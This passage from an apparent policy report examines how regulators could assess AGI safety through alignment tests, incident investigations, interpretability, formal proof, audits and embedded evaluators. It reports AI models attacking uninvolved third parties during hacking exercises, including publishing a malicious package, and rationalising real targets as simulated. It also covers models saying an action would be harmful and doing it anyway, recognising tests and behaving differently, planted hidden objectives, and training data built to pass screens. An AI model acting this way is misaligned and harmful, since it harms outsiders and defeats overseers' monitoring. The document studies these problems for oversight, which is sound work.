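Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped the run just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of past work that the model relies on when a task outgrows its memory. This information indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

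The additions changed the model's answers but not its behavior. With about four of them in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Only adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack made a large difference, and it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

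This result is a strong reason for regulators not to rely on what a model says about its values. The result was not limited to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. The result does depend on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

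Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the behaviour to "motivated reasoning". They catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 usually cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task.

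The same team built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the problem was. In each one, a model is stuck on a hacking exercise and could make progress by attacking an uninvolved third party.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the attack | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
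| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom of the table have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it could not see how to make the attack work, so its score is closer to evidence of inability, and a more capable model might not score zero. OpenAI's next two models in the table scored 7% and 32%. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, which is more encouraging. But its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so its true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 3% if attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result.

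Anthropic's newer models may also have done better because they suspected a test of alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead overstate how often it would attack a target it thought was real, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

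Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Models sometimes say this during real work too, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal use. An assessor should give good behaviour little weight if the model seems to have recognised the test. A regulator could ask the developer to report, alongside each result, how often the model showed signs of test awareness and how it behaved in the runs where it showed none. The absence of such signs does not prove that the model was unaware of the test, however. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time.

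More realistic tests would help, and the most realistic setting is actual work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. It concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but should not be the main means of control, and that developers should widen access in stages and watch what happens. For an AGI, some of the evidence therefore has to come from real work, so the early stages need limits strict enough to contain the system if it misbehaves.

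### What incidents reveal

Investigators can study cases in which a model misbehaved while doing its job, when nobody had set out to test its character. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left internet access on.

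Finding the incidents took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It came across the fourth while assembling records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious. A developer that reports "no incidents" should therefore have to say where and how it looked.

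The investigators read the models' written reasoning and interrupted copies of each run to question the model. They also restarted runs from chosen points with altered information, much as AISI did. This last method is the closest to a controlled experiment, because it can show whether a piece of information affected what the model did.

It also overturned the company's first explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In one incident, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from that run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of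 the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only about 1% of them that way.

Stronger evidence changed the model's statements far more than its actions. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Telling the model unambiguously that it was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

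Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. If a safety case depends on an instruction that the model receives at the start of a long task, the assessor should ask for evidence that the instruction still works at the end.

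In another incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped attacking. But when Anthropic reran the episode, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, so its restraint may have been luck. A regulator who read only the original log would have credited the model with good judgment.

Incident investigations start only after something has gone wrong, and they are best at preventing the same incident from happening again. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe. None of its hacking exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added one that does, and expects other gaps remain.

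The new test also shows how much a result depends on who designs the scenario. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 attempted an attack in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Both results can be right, because the tests use different situations and count different actions. But a developer that could choose which test to report could make Opus 5 look about 30 times safer.

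### Training records and hidden objectives

Training records show what data a developer used and which behaviour it rewarded. In principle, they could show why a model behaves badly and whether the cause is gone. Anthropic searched its records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples of such reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test, but none of these findings establishes what caused it.

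Searches go better when there is something definite to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The aim was to exploit a list of invented biases in reward models, the separate programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, the model put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong, and it was trained to conceal why. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

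That is good evidence that access matters, and weaker evidence that auditors could find a real hidden aim. The researchers planted the aim partly by training the model on documents that described the invented biases, so a team could find those descriptions with the right search of the data. A real model's aims might come from millions of small influences, with no description of the aims in any of them. Still, if a developer regularly planted aims in test models and recorded how many its auditors missed, a regulator would have some idea of how much to trust the auditors when they found nothing.

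Developers may also offer as evidence that they screened the training data for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) reports that data can pass such a screen and still misalign a model. The researchers asked Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practise against the screen. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mainly by using fiction and role-play. Ordinary data is not written to beat a screen, so the experiment does not show that screening is useless. The result matters more where AI systems write training data for their successors, because a misaligned system could try to pass on its aims. In that case the developer would do well to keep the screen secret from the model that writes the data and limit its number of attempts.

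### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. If it worked well enough, an assessor could check whether a model was planning something without relying on its behaviour or its words.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The tool consists of two copies of a model trained together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activation. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release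 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested, although neither its behaviour nor its written reasoning would have revealed this.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not require the description to be true. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can contain fabrications. In the Mythos 5 investigation, interpretability gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic's investigators trusted the written reasoning more because they had more experience interpreting it.

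A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence of how it will behave. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour.

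Partly for these reasons, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain a model completely, towards tools that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar shift a year earlier. Some of the Anthropic team's tools already underlie monitors in daily use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An assurance report could therefore use interpretability to support or challenge a claim about a model's aims, but no such claim should yet rest on interpretability alone.

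In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that neural networks tangle unrelated ideas together, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If it is right, progress could be much faster than Lindsey's account implies. To support a safety claim, an assessor would still have to use what individual neurons do to predict what the whole model will do in a new situation.

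### Mathematical proof

All the evidence so far comes from samples, whether of behaviour, past events or internal activity. A proof covers every case at once. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of high-stakes systems should aim for this kind of assurance. Their approach has three parts:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
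- a **safety specification**, which states in mathematical terms which outcomes are unacceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

Suppose an AI system designs the rule by which an insulin pump sets its doses. The world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below 3 millimoles per litre, which is dangerously low. The verifier would prove that the rule keeps blood sugar at or above this level for every patient and meal that the equations allow, so nobody would have to trust the AI that designed the rule.

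For decades the main practical objection to computer-checked proofs was the labour involved. That objection became much weaker in 2026. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human version takes up about 15,000 pages. Anthropic's agents did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Verifying programs is more relevant to safety than verifying mathematics, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to verify software on a much larger scale.

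A regulator could therefore reasonably start asking for proofs about the software *around* an AGI, such as the programs that control its permissions or enforce a spending limit. Proofs would be valuable there because a capable system may search for flaws that no tester thought of. But the developer has to choose carefully what to prove and what to assume. In Anthropic's incidents, a flawless proof about the isolation software would not have helped if it assumed that staff had configured the network correctly.

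Deciding what to prove is just as hard when proofs are easy to produce. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, "this system will not seriously harm people" has no agreed mathematical statement. A specification that counts only deaths would allow the system to ruin someone financially, while one that forbids every action that leaves anybody worse off would forbid almost everything a business does. The world model can also be wrong. If the equations for the insulin pump leave out the effect of a fever, the pump could harm a feverish patient even though the proof contains no error.

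Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that these problems make formal verification nearly unworkable against the most serious threats. Proofs are about symbols, and Dickson does not expect anyone in the near future to model human bodies or societies in enough detail to prove much about them. Inspectors would also have to keep checking that the physical system still matched the one in the proof.

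Supporters reply that the world model does not have to be complete. It can use wide ranges for whatever is uncertain, so that the proof holds for every value in those ranges. Nora Ammann argues along these lines in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model need only be adequate for the decision in question. This is convincing for the insulin pump, because engineers could allow for fevers by widening the range of responses and accepting slightly less precise doses.

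Proof is much less convincing for an AGI that talks to millions of people and writes software for thousands of companies. A cautious model of everything those people might do with its advice would include so many disasters that no useful system could be proved safe. Proof works better when a very capable AI does bounded jobs and people receive only results that come with a proof. An AGI that designed insulin pumps, chips and power-grid controllers this way would be far more useful than any narrow system today, though its customers could ask it only for jobs of this kind.

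AI can also help write the specifications, but people then have to read them. If the specification for a power grid runs to 5,000 lines, a misaligned system might hide a dangerous exception in one line, and the verifier would not flag it because it only checks whether the specification is met.

### Do several weak kinds of evidence add up?

Since none of this evidence is strong enough alone, developers combine it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the nature of the training Anthropic actually used, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

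Whether four moderate reasons make one strong reason depends on whether they could all be wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any checks, that a model has dangerous hidden aims. Each check passes every safe model but also misses 30% of dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, a dangerous model gets through four checks with a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it has passed all four is then

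0.1 × 0.0081 ÷ (0.1 × 0.0081 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09%,

or about 1 in 1,100.

Suppose instead that a fifth of dangerous models can recognise every check and behave perfectly in all of them, while the others get through each check 12.5% of the time. Each check still misses 30% of dangerous models (20% plus 12.5% of the remaining 80%). Examining the checks one at a time would show no difference from the first case, but about 20% of dangerous models now get through all four.

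| Checks passed | Remaining risk if misses are independent | Remaining risk if a fifth of dangerous models deceive every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| 10 | Less than 0.0001% | 2.2% |

After four checks, the risk is 24 times as high as it would be if the checks were independent, and further checks of the same kind barely reduce it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, at least two of the four lines of evidence may fail together, because the company's good experience with earlier models depends partly on tests that those models may also have recognised.

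An assessor can look for such shared flaws by asking what would fool both checks in each pair. The developer could also plant different hidden aims in 50 models, run every check on all of them, and see whether the same few models keep escaping detection. Models that are really deceptive may evade the checks better than models with planted aims, so this test would probably still make the checks look more reliable than they are.

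The most valuable check to add is one that fails for a different reason than the existing checks. In the example, a fifth check that caught only half of the deceivers would cut the remaining risk from 2.2% to 1.1%. No number of extra checks of the existing kind could do this. Tools that read the model's internal activity are the best candidates, as long as the developer does not also train the model against them, since that could teach it to hide its aims from them too.

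## Who would check the report, and with what access?

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases where its Claude models had broken into outside systems. Nobody else could check the result without access to the same records. How far a regulator can rely on an assurance report therefore depends on who checks it and what the developer lets them see.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

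| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
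| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, computing records, safety cases, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, all training data, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
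| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them |

Suppose a developer ran a hacking test five times and reported only the lowest score. At the first level, auditors would run their own tests and might get a higher score, but they would not learn about the other four runs. At the second, they would find those runs only if the logs they sampled included them. At the third, they would have seen all five runs as they happened, unless someone had tampered with the monitoring. At the fourth, deleting the logs should not hide the runs, because records from the chips would show more computing than the developer had reported.

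In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called the first level the peak of current practice. One of their examples is METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, for which METR read an unredacted draft and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. They recommended the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, non-government bodies that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in a system built on private auditors. However, the paper openly acknowledges that the lower levels can establish little.

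Money is not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level one $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. Even $5 million a year would be about 0.15% of what a developer must spend on AI to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

The missing pieces are mostly technical. The third level needs a safe way to show auditors a model's weights, software that detects undisclosed changes, and reliable accounts of how the company uses its chips. One idea is "proof of training", cryptographic evidence of how a company produced a particular model. The fourth level also needs chips that can prove which programs they ran, and logging software with a mathematical proof of correctness. Inspectors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Early versions of some of this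 exist. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out a system that lets an auditor test a model without revealing the test to the model's owner or the model to the auditor, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Easier ways to produce computer-checked proofs should help with the logging software.

### Which level an AGI would need

A report on an AGI needs the fourth level if the auditor must rule out deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical person would not rely on a third-level audit when the stakes are very high. The third level also assumes that the monitoring works as intended, but an AGI that writes the company's software might be able to alter the monitoring without any employee knowing.

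Even a fourth-level audit, which is meant to catch a company that cheats, could miss an AGI that had hidden its aims from an honest developer. The auditors could confirm every record in the company's files and still reach the same wrong conclusion as the developer. The report would therefore have to state the auditors' confidence in the company's honesty separately from their confidence about the model's aims.

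For now, a regulator can get only reports that assume the developer is not lying. It could require the auditor to mark each conclusion that depends on this assumption, and ask for heavy penalties for misleading an auditor.

### Why the audit has to cover the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger from the company that built it, because the company may be running a more capable model internally, with fewer safeguards than the product the auditor examined. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have missed the stronger internal model that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Safeguards may also differ between groups of users, as when Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats.

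A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request might carry it out if another program splits the request into ten harmless-looking pieces. A company may also protect the service its customers use much better than the computers that store its models. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

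They want auditors to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions together. Seeing how the company makes decisions also helps an auditor decide how far to trust the rest. If staff wrote a risk assessment the night before a release, after managers had announced the date, the auditor should give it less weight. METR took this company-wide view when it assessed four developers in early 2026, and each developer provided its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning.

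### What auditors need to see

For an AGI, the minimum would include:

- the model's weights and internal activity, with permission to train it further and to remove its safeguards;
- training data, training logs and earlier versions of the model, to find out which behaviour the developer rewarded;
- records of all computing use, to reveal training runs that the company did not mention;
- a list of every internal use, with the permissions each copy of the model has and the logs of what it did;
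- private interviews with staff of the auditor's choice, including people outside the safety team;
- minutes, incident reports and records of who approved each release, and who objected.

Computing records have to be nearly complete to be useful. A company with 100,000 chips could complete the 29-day training run described earlier on only 8,000 of them by spreading it over a year. An auditor who could account for 90% of the company's computing could not rule out that the remaining 10% had produced another frontier model.

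A developer may have good reasons to refuse some requests, but it should have to state those reasons. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal. Otherwise a company could improve its report by hiding its worst records.

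Companies in other industries already show outsiders valuable secrets. Before a merger, the buyer and seller may set up a "clean team" whose members can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. An AI company can have auditors work in its offices on monitored laptops, and can divide the secrets so that no auditor sees all of them. The auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on them, so the tests should run where its staff cannot watch.

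Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an auditor that held the weights of an AGI would attract far more capable attackers. Keeping the weights on the developer's premises avoids creating a second place to steal them from.

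### Government testers

Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would put the Department of Energy, which already oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of the testing. The department could demand a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. A developer that refused would face daily fines. No private assessor has comparable power. But the bill's list of materials doesn't include staff interviews or records of decisions, so the department might learn much less about the company than about the model.

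The tests would be classified. Each developer would get a formal report on its own system, and Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight that summarised the results, with yearly updates. The bill does not require a public version. Secrecy makes sense for a test in which a model explains how to make a weapon, but less so for a finding that a model tried to disable its monitoring, because customers and other researchers would need to know about it.

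Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and retain enough experts or keep up with the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute is a good counterexample, since its replays of the Mythos 5 incident were more informative than most tests companies publish. Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. S. 2938 gives some grounds for this worry, because its testing programme would also draw up options for government control of superintelligence, including nationalisation.

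### Private verifiers under licence

Brundage and colleagues prefer that private organisations do the audits while a public authority sets the standards and punishes bad work, as with company accounts. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers fit this pattern. Private firms can usually pay higher salaries than a government department, and several firms may try different methods. Officials also get the full findings at the same time as the developer, so the company cannot hide a bad result from them. The main weakness of this arrangement is that each developer would hire its own verifier.

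### Assessors inside the company

The newest arrangement does not depend on a law. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to a report on a Ukrainian news site, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in defined categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

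OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learned from rewards.
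- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal activity of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer that kept an AGI internal could use the same restriction to withhold all of the assessors' findings about it from the public.

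Assessors' access to staff and their messages is also disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without being approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage most people who have something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

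Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from unfounded rumours. But if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a month, and Apollo had no access to that monitor's logs, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

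| Arrangement | Who publishes | What others can remove or delay | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No public report required | The tests are classified | The Department of Energy, which reports to the developer and Congress |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, within 30 days | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | The Department of Commerce and the developer |
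| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can require redactions in defined categories but cannot veto a report | Anthropic, with no duty to share them with a regulator |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | The assessors | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and a delay before publication | OpenAI; its board's safety committee also gets Transluce's |

METR's access at Anthropic resembles the second assurance level, but allows freer contact with staff than that level requires. Transluce's pilot is closer to the first level. Neither arrangement gives the reviewer authority to examine any part of the company it chooses, which the third level requires.

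### What happened when METR published

The first report from METR's deeper access at Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

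The public could not check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the defined categories it described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a better research method could speed up the race that many people want to slow down. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing.

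A reason to keep evidence from competitors does not justify keeping it from public authorities. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted report from Anthropic, which declined. He asked again in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), requesting the report in confidence by 11 December. As long as such assessments rest on contracts between companies and their assessors, Anthropic can refuse. A law could give the regulator every full report and require it to protect the secrets inside.

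Delays need a limit too. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but if the finding is that managers ignored a warning, waiting mostly helps the managers. A regulator could allow a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, for security problems only. Left to themselves, companies will ask for more control than this. Before either Anthropic or OpenAI announced its terms, Reuters found that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

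### Keeping the auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as a warning. Auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients have a strong reason not to upset them. Some professional rules treat a client as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Paying auditors from a fund that all developers pay into would help more, particularly if a public body also decided who audits whom.

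An auditor that takes no payment from a developer can still be under pressure to please it, because the developer controls access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment, and OpenAI will decide whether it can. A law that prevented a developer from dismissing an auditor without the regulator's consent would reduce this pressure.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant. METR discloses strong ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record on independence is better than the essay suggests, because METR publicly found that Anthropic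 had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Still, assessors who work beside a company's staff every day may gradually come to see things as they do. The same can happen to the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR, though they work for an authority that can punish the bank.

The field is small, so strict independence rules have drawbacks. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgments of both. People also move between organisations. By the time Singer and colleagues published their advice on California's law, one of the writers had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer had gone to the state office that receives developers' reports. Such moves can make it awkward to criticise a possible future employer, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

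Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods between jobs at AI companies and jobs at their auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. If these rules left too few experts, a recent employee could answer a narrow technical question for an audit that someone else leads. Specialists in biology or computer security could contribute in the same way. Auditors can use AI to read millions of logs, but they should avoid relying on the model they are auditing, which might fail to flag its own misconduct.

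Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from that work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. This body could repeat a sample of audits from the original evidence and publish how often each firm had missed something. Inspections would also discourage audits that only tick boxes, if the inspectors looked for missed dangers as well as missing paperwork. A regulator could require auditors to spend perhaps a fifth of their time on questions the company had not agreed to in advance, so that they have room to find such dangers.

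Many people believe that a clean financial audit means there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Accountants call this the expectations gap, and the profession has never closed it. A headline saying that an outside body had "approved" an AGI would mislead people in the same way. The first page of the audit should therefore state the assurance level, what the auditors could not see, and whether they would have caught the company lying.

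## Could any report justify building superintelligence?

An auditor with access to all of a company's records might still be unable to judge a superintelligence. Suppose the system invents a new way to train its successor and supports it with 3,000 pages of experiments. The auditor could repeat some of the experiments, but would miss any flaw that only a better researcher could see.

People can sometimes judge experts who know more than they do. A jury with no medical training can decide a malpractice case after hearing doctors on both sides, because each side has the knowledge and the motive to expose the other's mistakes. No human expert could do the same against a superintelligence, so the main proposal for judging one is to have other AI systems expose its mistakes. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of effectively supervising a system that is more capable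 than its supervisors.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. If each claim in an argument rests on ten smaller claims, and this continues for five levels, the argument ends in 100,000 basic claims, too many for a person to check. But the opponent can pick the weakest claim at each level, so after five choices the judge has to rule on only one of the basic claims. A debater that lies should lose, because its opponent can direct the judge to the false claim.

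*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares debate to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best, even though the players tried only a tiny fraction of the possible moves. In theory, if both debaters had unlimited computing power and argued perfectly, a judge with modest abilities could get the right answer even to problems whose full solutions nobody could read. It is unclear whether this result holds for real systems, which have limited computing power.

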